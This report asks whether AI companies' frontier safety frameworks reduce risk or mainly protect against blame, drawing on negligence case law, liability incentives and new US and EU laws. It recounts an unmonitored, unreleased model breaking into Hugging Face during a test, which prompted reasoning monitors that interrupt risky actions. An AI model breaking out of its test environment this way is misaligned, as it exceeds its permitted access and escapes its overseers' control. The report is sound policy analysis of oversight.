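# Do industry-standard safety practices at AI companies reduce risk or protect against blame?

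## What frontier safety frameworks are and why their similarity is disputed

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about them. "Frontier" models are the most advanced general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and California and the European Union had begun to ask large developers for such documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

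The frameworks are similar, at least in outline. Most list abilities that would make a model dangerous and commit the company to test for them and add protections if a test finds one. The reason for the similarity is disputed. AI companies may have converged on these measures because they reduce risk, just as airlines run much the same pre-flight checks because the checks prevent crashes. Or each company may have found an easy way to look no worse than the others. Courts, legislators and customers who rely on these documents need to know which explanation is right.

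### One threshold and its safeguards

Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as blocking dangerous requests, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or delaying a release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure and splits it into two decisions. The company first decides whether a model has the dangerous ability. If the model has it, the company then decides whether the safeguards lower the risk enough to continue training the model or release it.

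OpenAI made both decisions in the summer of 2026 about a model called Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

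OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. Further tests showed that Astra had reached the Critical level, as it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, lists the safeguards that the company then thought sufficient. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and Astra refused 91.5% of them in tests built to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cyber abilities.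 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that Astra went on general release two days later.

The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it watches, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI made it mandatory for its most capable training runs after a different, unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. Nobody had been monitoring that model. OpenAI planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations, but the company itself had written the threshold and judged Astra's safeguards good enough.

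Besides thresholds and safeguards, frameworks usually specify when tests take place, what would make the company halt development or release, who inside the company oversees the process, and how the company may revise the document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets out these parts with excerpts from each company. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did much to spread the idea of such frameworks.

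### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published the third such framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised in the commitments to publish frameworks, and four more companies joined later.

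The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only four published frameworks in September 2024. By November 2025 at least twelve had been published or announced, more than half of them that year, according to a key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR's December list consists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six companies that had signed at Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

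The usual count of frameworks is still twelve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used that figure in July 2026, and the November 2026 copy of METR's index, *Published company policies*, gives no new total. The frameworks have kept changing. Anthropic's is now in its ninth version, 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Meta has renamed its framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites an October 2026 version of it.

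Two companies now keep a compliance document separate from their own safety framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's new law, Senate Bill 53. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, written around the Californian law and the European code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Google DeepMind had not made this split by its April 2026 update, which a staff member of the research group GovAI tentatively welcomed in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. When a company keeps two documents, outsiders can compare what it does for the regulator with what it has promised voluntarily.

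### Liability cover and career cover

Negligence law helps explain what a company could gain by resembling its peers. Negligence is legal liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm, only that the defendant fell short of the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires, and that this caused the injury. In a new industry, nobody may have spelled out that level, so lawyers on both sides look to industry custom, which is what most firms in the industry actually do, whether or not it is written down. A court may give custom a lot of weight or rather little.

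Liability cover is the legal protection a company gets when it can show that it followed accepted practice. Suppose a customer slips on a wet supermarket floor, and the manager produces a log showing that staff inspected the aisle every half hour, as other supermarkets do. The log will help in court even if these inspections prevent very few falls.

Career cover is the protection from blame that an individual gains by deciding as their peers would have, whether or not a lawsuit is likely. A head teacher who closes the school on a snowy morning, when every other school in town has closed, will hear few complaints even if the roads turn out to be clear. Keeping it open would make them personally answerable for any injury. The head of safety at an AI company faces a similar choice between the tests that rivals run and an unfamiliar test that might work better.

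Neither kind of cover implies that the practice is useless. Somebody does mop the supermarket floor.

### Three explanations for the similarity

The frameworks may be similar because the companies have learned the same lessons. They face similar dangers and consult many of the same experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers followed nuclear energy, finance and national security in reserving exceptional precautions for the gravest risks, and took methods for imagining attacks from cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) writes that it wanted its policy to be "exportable" and hoped that others would draw on it. This is good evidence that ideas spread, but weaker evidence that they are right, because companies that read one another's policies have not reached their conclusions independently. If Anthropic's first policy left something out, companies that used it as a model may have left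 it out too.

The frameworks may also be similar because outside bodies asked all the companies for the same things. METR had recommended five main components for a framework, and the Seoul commitments called for thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine texts, including American state bills, the European code and the Seoul commitments. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since most frameworks date from around or after the Seoul deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five leading companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached.

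However, outside demands don't explain the early frameworks well, because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs months before the Seoul summit and well before California legislated. Companies also influenced governments. CSIS describes a "coevolution" of the two, in which the stricter state bills failed and the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. When a legislature requires a practice it took from industry, the law is not new evidence that the practice works.

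The suspicious explanation is defensive conformity, which means adopting a practice because peers have it and it protects the adopter, whatever its effect on risk. Sociologists use a broader term, institutional isomorphism, for the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike. Companies have little reason to admit to a defensive motive, so the evidence has to come from their conduct. Anterola and colleagues found that thresholds differ substantially between companies and often cannot be compared or audited. A company can therefore claim commitments like its competitors' while acting on weaker triggers. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect from it, while version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Companies seeking protection from blame might well produce frameworks that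 are alike in outline but loose in substance, but so might companies that honestly disagree about a new and poorly measured danger.

All three explanations can be true at once. A company may test for help with biological weapons because its researchers fear that outcome, because it signed the Seoul commitments, and because its lawyers like it to run the same test as everyone else. Other industries show the same mixture. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), a study of AI risk management at financial firms, attributes part of their convergence to regulatory pressure and concludes that other causes must account for the rest. Looking at situations in which the motives would lead to different conduct is therefore more useful than searching for a company's one true motive.

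### What each explanation predicts

Four such situations stand out.

| Situation | Shared lessons | Outside demands | Defensive conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard becomes costly | The company keeps it while the harm avoided seems worth the price | The company keeps what the rule or pledge requires and trims the rest | The company keeps the cheap, visible parts and pays for the others only if peers do |
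| A rival drops it | The company keeps it, unless the rival had evidence that it fails | The company keeps it as long as the demand stands | The company soon drops it too |
| Nobody outside can check it | Daily practice still matches the document | Practice slips towards the minimum, most of all where penalties are weak | Effort moves to whatever outsiders can see |
| Somebody counts the harm | Harm falls where companies adopt the practice | Harm falls if the demand was well aimed | Blame and legal exposure fall, and harm may not |

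OpenAI's monitoring uses a lot of computing power. Committing that much after a break-in suggests that the company learned a lesson, but a company trying to avoid blame would also have done so under public scrutiny, only weeks after an embarrassing incident. The evidence that OpenAI had learned a lesson would be stronger if it committed as much after a quiet year in which rivals did nothing comparable.

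Even a sincere company may have reason to drop a safeguard when a rival does, so this case is less clear than the table suggests. If the rival offers an equally capable model without the safeguard, malicious users can switch to it, and the company's own safeguard prevents less harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind expects its framework to reduce risk effectively for society only if other organisations provide similar protection. The Frontier Model Forum calls the danger in this reasoning "risk creep", in which each developer compares its model with a world that the others have already made riskier. A company that first measures how dropping its safeguard would change the risk, and publishes the result, has a better claim to good faith than one that only cites the competition.

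Decoupling, a gap between formal policy and daily practice, is a worry where outsiders cannot check. The unmonitored model that broke into Hugging Face was running inside OpenAI, out of public view. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A single lapse is equally consistent with misjudgment and neglect, but repeated lapses clustered where outsiders cannot see would be harder to attribute to misjudgment.

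Counting harm is the most direct check and the hardest to carry out. California's law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Events of that size are rare, so a few years without one would prove little about any safeguard. Smaller incidents and near misses provide some evidence, as do decades of accident figures from older industries. Counting is still worthwhile because the other three situations mainly reveal motives, and a safeguard can work or do nothing whether a company adopted it with good motives or only to avoid lawsuits.

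## What following industry practice is worth in a negligence case

Following industry practice helps a company defend itself against a negligence claim, but it is rarely enough to win the case. In most American cases, the court or jury decides what reasonable care required and treats other firms' conduct only as evidence. Medicine is the main exception. Matching its rivals' practices therefore protects an AI company from liability only to the extent that judges and jurors think those practices were careful enough.

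Custom bears mostly on whether the defendant fell short of the standard of care, which is one of the things the plaintiff (the person who sues) has to prove.

### Weighing a precaution against a risk

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the standard negligence instruction that California judges give to jurors. Jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, but the instruction includes no method for deciding this.

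The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Under the Hand formula, a precaution is due when

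B < P × L

Hand concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours because the busy wartime harbour made such an accident easy to foresee.

Suppose a shop could fit a $200 handrail to a staircase where there is a 1% chance of a fall costing $50,000. The expected loss is $500, so the shop should fit the handrail if it would prevent the fall. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so the calculation should use the drop in probability. If the handrail cuts the chance of a fall from 1% to 0.8%, it prevents $100 of expected loss, and the shop can reasonably do without it.

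Judges seldom have such figures, and Hand admitted in a later case that the quantities are hard to measure. The problem is extreme for frontier AI. OpenAI can calculate the cost of its new monitoring, but nobody can say with similar confidence how likely a catastrophe is without it. When a court can't make the calculation, it is natural to look at which precautions other firms thought worth paying for.

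### Two tugs without working radios

Hand had faced that temptation fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, in a case about two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928 they headed north from Virginia, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that stretch of coast. The next day a gale caught them off Atlantic City and each tug lost its last barge, though the crews survived. Four other tugs with similar tows had sheltered at the Breakwater, and three of their captains testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The radios on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* belonged to the captains, and neither worked properly.

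In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held the tugs' owner liable because he thought custom required them to carry radio receivers, although no statute did. A captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs had radios, and Coxe described their use as almost a universal practice.

On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) reached the same result without relying on custom. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left the matter to their crews. Hand held that the owner was not excused just because the trade as a whole had not yet adopted radios. What is reasonable is usually also common, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must in the end say what care requires. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave the captain of a slow, unwieldy tow storm warnings he could get no other way.

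Some tugs carried radios, although people often retell the case as if none had. Hand used this mixed practice against the owner, reasoning that where some had thought radios necessary, the court could say that they were right and the others "too slack". His remarks about a whole industry falling behind went further than the facts required, but later courts have adopted them.

The mixed practice also supplied much of the evidence. The captains who sheltered had shown what a prudent person with a radio would do, and the cargo owners would have had a harder case if every tug had sailed on. AI companies have a similar legal reason to keep their safety practices alike. If only one developer tests for a danger, a person injured by another developer's system can use that testing as evidence. If no developer runs the test, the plaintiff has to persuade a jury that it was both possible and worth running.

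Custom still deserves some weight, because firms that have run the same machines for decades know better than a judge which precautions work, often from accidents. But custom is a better guide when the people at risk are also the customers, because they can demand more safety and pay for it. The owners of the coal could have chosen a tug company with radios. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a stranger started with a chatbot's help had no such choice, so there is less reason to expect industry custom to protect that person.

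### Why doctors get more deference

In malpractice cases, courts have largely let the medical profession set the standard of care. A doctor must show the skill that members of the profession in good standing ordinarily show, and other doctors testify to what that is. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) links this deference to two features of medicine: judges and jurors lack the knowledge to second-guess a diagnosis, and licensing bodies can discipline a careless doctor whether or not a patient sues.

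The Supreme Court of Washington State departed from the rule in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing her eye doctors for years before they measured the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys sight. By then she was 32 and had lost her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not call for routine pressure tests on patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent, reasoning that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and it quoted Hand on industries that lag.

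The Hand formula gives a rough check on that decision. If loss of sight is valued at $1 million, purely for illustration, a one-in-25,000 chance of preventing it is worth $40 per patient. A quick pressure test might well cost less than that. But the $40 figure assumes that one test is enough, treatment always works and nobody suffers from a false alarm. A profession may have good reasons for a custom that looks lax in court, where the only patient present is the one in 25,000 who was harmed. Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard the following year, and few courts elsewhere followed *Helling*.

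Doctors' adoption of X-rays shows that a wish for legal protection can also spread a useful practice. American courts began to accept X-ray images as evidence in malpractice cases in the 1890s, while many doctors still regarded the machines as a curiosity. Hurwitz and Lu, citing the historian Tal Golan, recount that surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly to protect themselves. Those X-rays could also help surgeons treat patients by showing where a bone was broken.

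Courts are unlikely to defer to AI developers as they do to doctors. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no professional body can bar a careless engineer from practising. Hurwitz and Lu think this may make courts less willing to presume that AI companies' practices are reasonable, and more likely to suspect that a young industry's precautions are lagging.

### What happened in 107 technology cases

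To learn how judges use standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near words such as "liability", and found 107 relevant cases. Hurwitz and a research assistant summarised each case and outlined the analysis. They used ChatGPT to look for further patterns in this material and write a first draft of the survey, which Hurwitz revised. The "standards" in these cases range from government rules and the specifications of engineering bodies to company manuals and custom.

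They conclude that complying with a standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour, and that breaking one is rarely enough to lose. In a 2022 case about a well and pump company, for example, a Washington appeals court rejected the argument that the applicable regulations set the standard of care. Courts often treat a standard as a minimum, so a defendant who met it may still have needed to do more. A standard may also have little to do with the danger that injured the plaintiff. And judges worry that jurors will mistake an official-looking document for the law, so much of the argument is about whether the jury should see it at all.

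Pennsylvania goes furthest in discounting compliance with industry standards. Its courts do not let manufacturers use compliance to defend a product's design in strict liability cases, where liability depends on the product and not on how careful the manufacturer was. At the other extreme, a few statutes make compliance a partial or complete defence. Without such a statute, compliance usually does not give a company immunity.

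Compliance does bring smaller benefits. Jurors in a negligence case normally hear about it. Courts also generally refuse to award punitive damages (extra sums meant to punish) against defendants who complied, because compliance suggests they did not consciously disregard the danger. Hurwitz and Lu found that when compliance has counted heavily, the plaintiff often had no concrete alternative to offer. Here too, a company benefits if its rivals have no better practices.

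The survey covers published decisions, so it leaves out the many cases that settle quietly. It also doesn't report how often compliant defendants win, which a company's lawyers would most like to know. Hurwitz drafted with ChatGPT, which can invent material. He asked the program whether it was doing so and told it to look for false citations, yet one footnote still merges two cases that the article cites separately elsewhere. The main conclusion is more reliable than the details because it agrees with Hand and with the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law.

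Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to give common practice even less weight than usual in AI cases. Custom is persuasive when it reflects long experience, and the AI industry has little. They expect published standards to matter at first mainly through expert witnesses, who will use them to explain to jurors what competent testing or monitoring looks like. But they also think a jury that doesn't know how to judge a training run may be tempted to treat following a recognised framework as good enough.

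Timing will also cause problems, because AI companies change their models and safeguards every few months. In a 2008 case about a lift for workers, a federal appeals court let the plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. Mississippi's highest court held in 2002 that a standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what an industry knew in 1974. If courts apply the same distinction to AI, a filter added after an accident may help show that the company could have built one earlier, but not that it knew it needed one.

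### Rules that a company writes for itself

A frontier safety framework is an internal policy that the company publishes. Courts usually admit such policies as evidence without treating them as the standard of care. In a 2022 case against a Michigan power company, the court considered both an industry electrical code and the company's own standards but treated neither as decisive. It gave more weight to a breach of the company's government permit.

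A company's safety policy can be used as evidence against it if the company doesn't follow it. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts prosecution in which the state had to prove negligence. One of the company's trucks had reversed over a police officer and killed him. The truck's reversing alarm was missing, although the company's own policy required one, and the prosecution could use that lapse as evidence of carelessness. An AI company that promises to test every new model and then skips a test would give a plaintiff the same kind of evidence.

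Plaintiffs sometimes go further and argue that a company took on a legal duty by adopting a policy. Courts are wary of this argument. They normally ask whether somebody relied on the promise or whether the company's conduct increased the danger, and an aspiration in a document meets neither test. A framework can also fail as a defence even when the company followed it exactly. Hurwitz and Lu imagine a companion chatbot for young people whose maker has a risk process that doesn't cover what the chatbot should do when a user talks about self-harm. Even if the maker proved that it followed the process, a jury could find the process inadequate.

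A lawyer who knows these cases has reason to prefer a framework that sounds firm but commits the company to little. A company can easily break a promise like "We will not release the model unless outside testers approve," but "we will consider appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break. Anterola and colleagues found that outsiders often cannot audit companies' thresholds, and such legal advice may be one reason. Vague wording also weakens a company's defense, because a policy that could be read to excuse anything is poor evidence of care.

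### Whether the whole AI industry is lagging

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that common practice at AI laboratories may already fall below reasonable practice. For example, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of an AI system that poses unacceptable risk, but many laboratories did not appear to have one. They reason that these laboratories seem to be in breach of their duty of care, because courts care about reasonable practice and NIST consulted widely before publishing its guidance.

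That goes too far, because NIST leaves companies free to use its guidance as they see fit, and in the cases Hurwitz and Lu discuss, departing from a standard was seldom enough to establish negligence. An injured person would also have to show that a plan to halt would have prevented the injury. The example is also out of date. The evidence that laboratories lacked such plans comes from 2024, when few had published a framework, and frameworks now usually describe what would make the company stop.

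The tug case may support Kierans and colleagues better than they realise. They describe sailing without a radio as common practice, but practice was mixed, as it is among AI developers. A company that has no usable plan to halt, while its competitors have one, is in much the same position as the *Hooper*'s owner. Their argument is weakest where all the companies omit the same precaution. Hand's reasoning allows a court to find a whole industry's practice negligent, but the plaintiff then has to show what a better precaution would have cost and prevented without a competitor's example to point to.

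### What a company saves by staying with its peers

To illustrate the incentives, suppose a company's AI model could cause $10 billion of harm. Taking as much care as its peers would cost the company $10 million and leave a 0.6% chance of that harm. Taking more care would cost $25 million and leave a 0.3% chance.

| | Peer-level care | Stronger care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $10 million | $25 million |
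| Expected harm | $60 million | $30 million |
| Total social cost | $70 million | $55 million |
| Company's expected cost if custom is conclusive | $10 million | $25 million |
| Company's expected cost if courts always condemn peer-level care | $70 million | $25 million |
| The same, if the company can pay only $2 billion | $22 million | $25 million |

Stronger care costs an extra $15 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. But if courts treat industry custom as conclusive, a company that does only what its peers do never pays for the harm. It saves $15 million, while others bear $30 million of expected harm that it could have prevented.

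Now suppose that a court would condemn peer-level care with probability q, and assume that courts never find stronger care negligent. The company's expected cost at peer level, in millions of dollars, is 10 + 60q. Stronger care costs it 25 and nothing more. The company moves up when

10 + 60q > 25, which means q > 0.25.

Even if the law is uncertain, a more than one-in-four chance that a court won't side with the industry is enough to change the company's behaviour.

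This no longer holds when the harm is larger than the company can pay. A company with only $2 billion to lose expects to pay 0.6% of that, or $12 million, if courts always condemn peer-level care. That is less than the extra $15 million for stronger care, so the company sticks with peer-level care whatever q is. It would need more than $2.5 billion at stake for stronger care to be worth buying, even if condemnation were certain. The largest AI companies could pay $10 billion, but an engineered pandemic could cost trillions.

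The assumption that stronger care is always safe in court is generous, because jurors who have just heard about a $10 billion disaster may not believe that anyone was careful. If they condemned half of the companies that took stronger care, q would have to exceed 0.5 before the company took it. A company also should not have to pay for harm that its carelessness did not cause. Half of the expected harm at peer level would remain under stronger care, so if courts could identify those cases, q would again have to exceed 0.5. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often require less proof of causation once carelessness is clear, which would bring the threshold back towards 0.25.

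Ramakrishnan has a similar example, with a $200 billion harm and a developer worth $5 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He writes that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the better programmes, but the incentive looks weaker on his own figures. With the basic programme, the developer's expected loss in court is at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. The advanced programme therefore saves money only if a court is more than 80% likely to find the basic one negligent, and the comprehensive one never does. He was comparing negligence with strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. His figures support that narrower comparison, because under strict liability the basic programme would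 be the cheapest choice for this developer.

He also says that under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that meeting or exceeding best practice offers some protection from ruin. This advice may well reduce risk if best practice is good, but if it is merely common, the advice leads the company to the peer-level column of the table.

### Reasons not to look for danger

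The example assumes that the company knows the odds, but liability can discourage companies from finding them out. When a company tests a product and finds a danger, it creates a record. Ramakrishnan explains that a plaintiff can use that record to show that the product was capable of causing the injury and that the company knew it. Knowing about the danger also exposes the company to punitive damages. A company that never ran the test has less evidence to hand over to a plaintiff. Lawyers have seen this pattern in lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where manufacturers have had reason to avoid studying their own products.

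The record can also help the company as evidence of diligence. In many dangerous industries, regulators require tests, which counters the incentive to avoid them. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because regulation is thin and society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. He argues from incentives and from older industries, and doesn't measure how AI companies behave. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which a company guided only by fear of lawsuits might have kept quiet. But outsiders can't count the tests that companies decided not to run.

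Liability can also distort how a company releases a model. If users reach the model through the company's servers, the company's logs may show who misused it. Victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used when the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download. A company that wanted to avoid liability might therefore publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law reduces this incentive somewhat, because a jury can find the choice of release careless.

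Industry custom makes companies' reluctance to test harder to overcome. If no developer studies a danger, a company that ignores it has followed industry practice and has no damaging documents in its files. A court could still find the whole industry too lax, as Hand said, but the plaintiff would need evidence about the danger, and the defendants would be the companies best placed to produce it.

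### What the lawsuits over chatbots have tested

Courts have so far tested little of this against AI developers. Most of the suits Ramakrishnan lists, up to about mid-2026, concern people who killed themselves or became delusional after long conversations with a chatbot. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide, produced the first important ruling among them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims. She treated the chatbot as a product and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury considered whether the company had been careful enough. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements to slow the growth of precedent, although such settlements may also lead companies to change their practices.

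*Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, bears more directly on industry custom. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested its GPT-4o model thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. A jury that accepted this would still have to decide whether the state of the art was good enough. A bank has also sued OpenAI over a man who killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that safety testing had been cut short. If the evidence supports that, the plaintiffs may not need to attack industry practice, because they could compare OpenAI's conduct with its own procedures.

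In the cases Ramakrishnan examined, AI developers said that they had taken reasonable precautions, and common practice is useful evidence for that kind of defence. He found no developer that had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

The closest thing to a verdict on this question came in August 2025, when a jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The judge had allowed Tesla to cite an industry standard that classifies such systems as needing a driver's constant supervision. Tesla still lost, which fits Hurwitz and Lu's view that a standard guarantees little. The case is limited evidence, though, because this standard sorts systems by level of automation and doesn't cover how to make them safe.

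The chatbot suits also don't involve the dangers that most frontier safety frameworks focus on, such as weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping human control. None of the rulings or settlements that Ramakrishnan lists resolves whether following a framework similar to other developers' counts as reasonable care.

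## How AI laws use the frameworks that companies write for themselves

Negligence courts judge a company's care after harm has happened, but AI statutes apply earlier. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine a developer that doesn't follow it. All three states judge a developer mainly against its own framework. None requires developers to match common practice or sets a level of risk that a model must stay below. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to an outside standard.

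| Law | Start date | Main yardstick | Penalty or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The company's own framework, described "in detail" | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | The company's own framework, with a yearly outside audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
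| EU Code of Practice | Rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The state of the art, and risks that are "acceptable" | The Commission can demand information or access to a model, or order a recall |

### California makes the promise binding

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. They include the company's capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of models used only by its own staff.

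The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the law requires its framework to describe how it "approaches" each topic. One of these topics is how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't have to adopt any particular standard or practice.

A short passage can apparently meet this requirement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's approach to frontier risks is informed by an international standard for managing AI, NIST's guidance and safety laws, and that it draws on METR's proposal and industry best practices. It doesn't list which practices OpenAI adopted or rejected. The chapter on information security is easier to check because it names the certificates OpenAI holds.

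Once the framework is public, California's attorney general can seek a fine if the company doesn't comply with it. The attorney general can seek the same fine for a missing document, an unreported incident, or a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

SB 53 doesn't make compliance a defence against other claims. Its duties add to those in other laws, so a company that fully follows its own framework can still lose a negligence case. But the company can use its compliance as evidence before a jury, and a clean record with the attorney general may impress jurors more than the framework's contents justify.

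The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that these companies build. A developer can therefore discount a danger if the instructions are in a library book, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. This limits appeals to marginal risk, at least where the danger lies in information, but it doesn't specify what threshold the company should set.

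### New York wants detail and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the original text with wording close to that of California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same ten topics as California's law, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law. The office can write rules to implement it and consider requiring further reports, which gives New York a way to respond if developers' documents lack detail.

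Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that it is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Most of the Act takes effect at the start of 2027, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to have a framework and the yearly audit both begin on 1 January 2028. The delay matters less for frameworks than for audits, because the same large companies will already be publishing frameworks for the other two states.

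The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the Act, where and why it departed from those requirements, and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

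The audit is a real check on decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, because an outsider examines what the company did. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, so a company that faithfully runs a weak test can still be found fully compliant if the framework calls for that test. The developer also picks and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. And DLA Piper finds no explicit right for state officials to see the unredacted report, so they may have to rely on a version that the company has edited.

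### Europe asks for the state of the art

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also show compliance in other ways. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

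The code's safety chapter covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Its first commitment, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping those risks acceptable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that suitable measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

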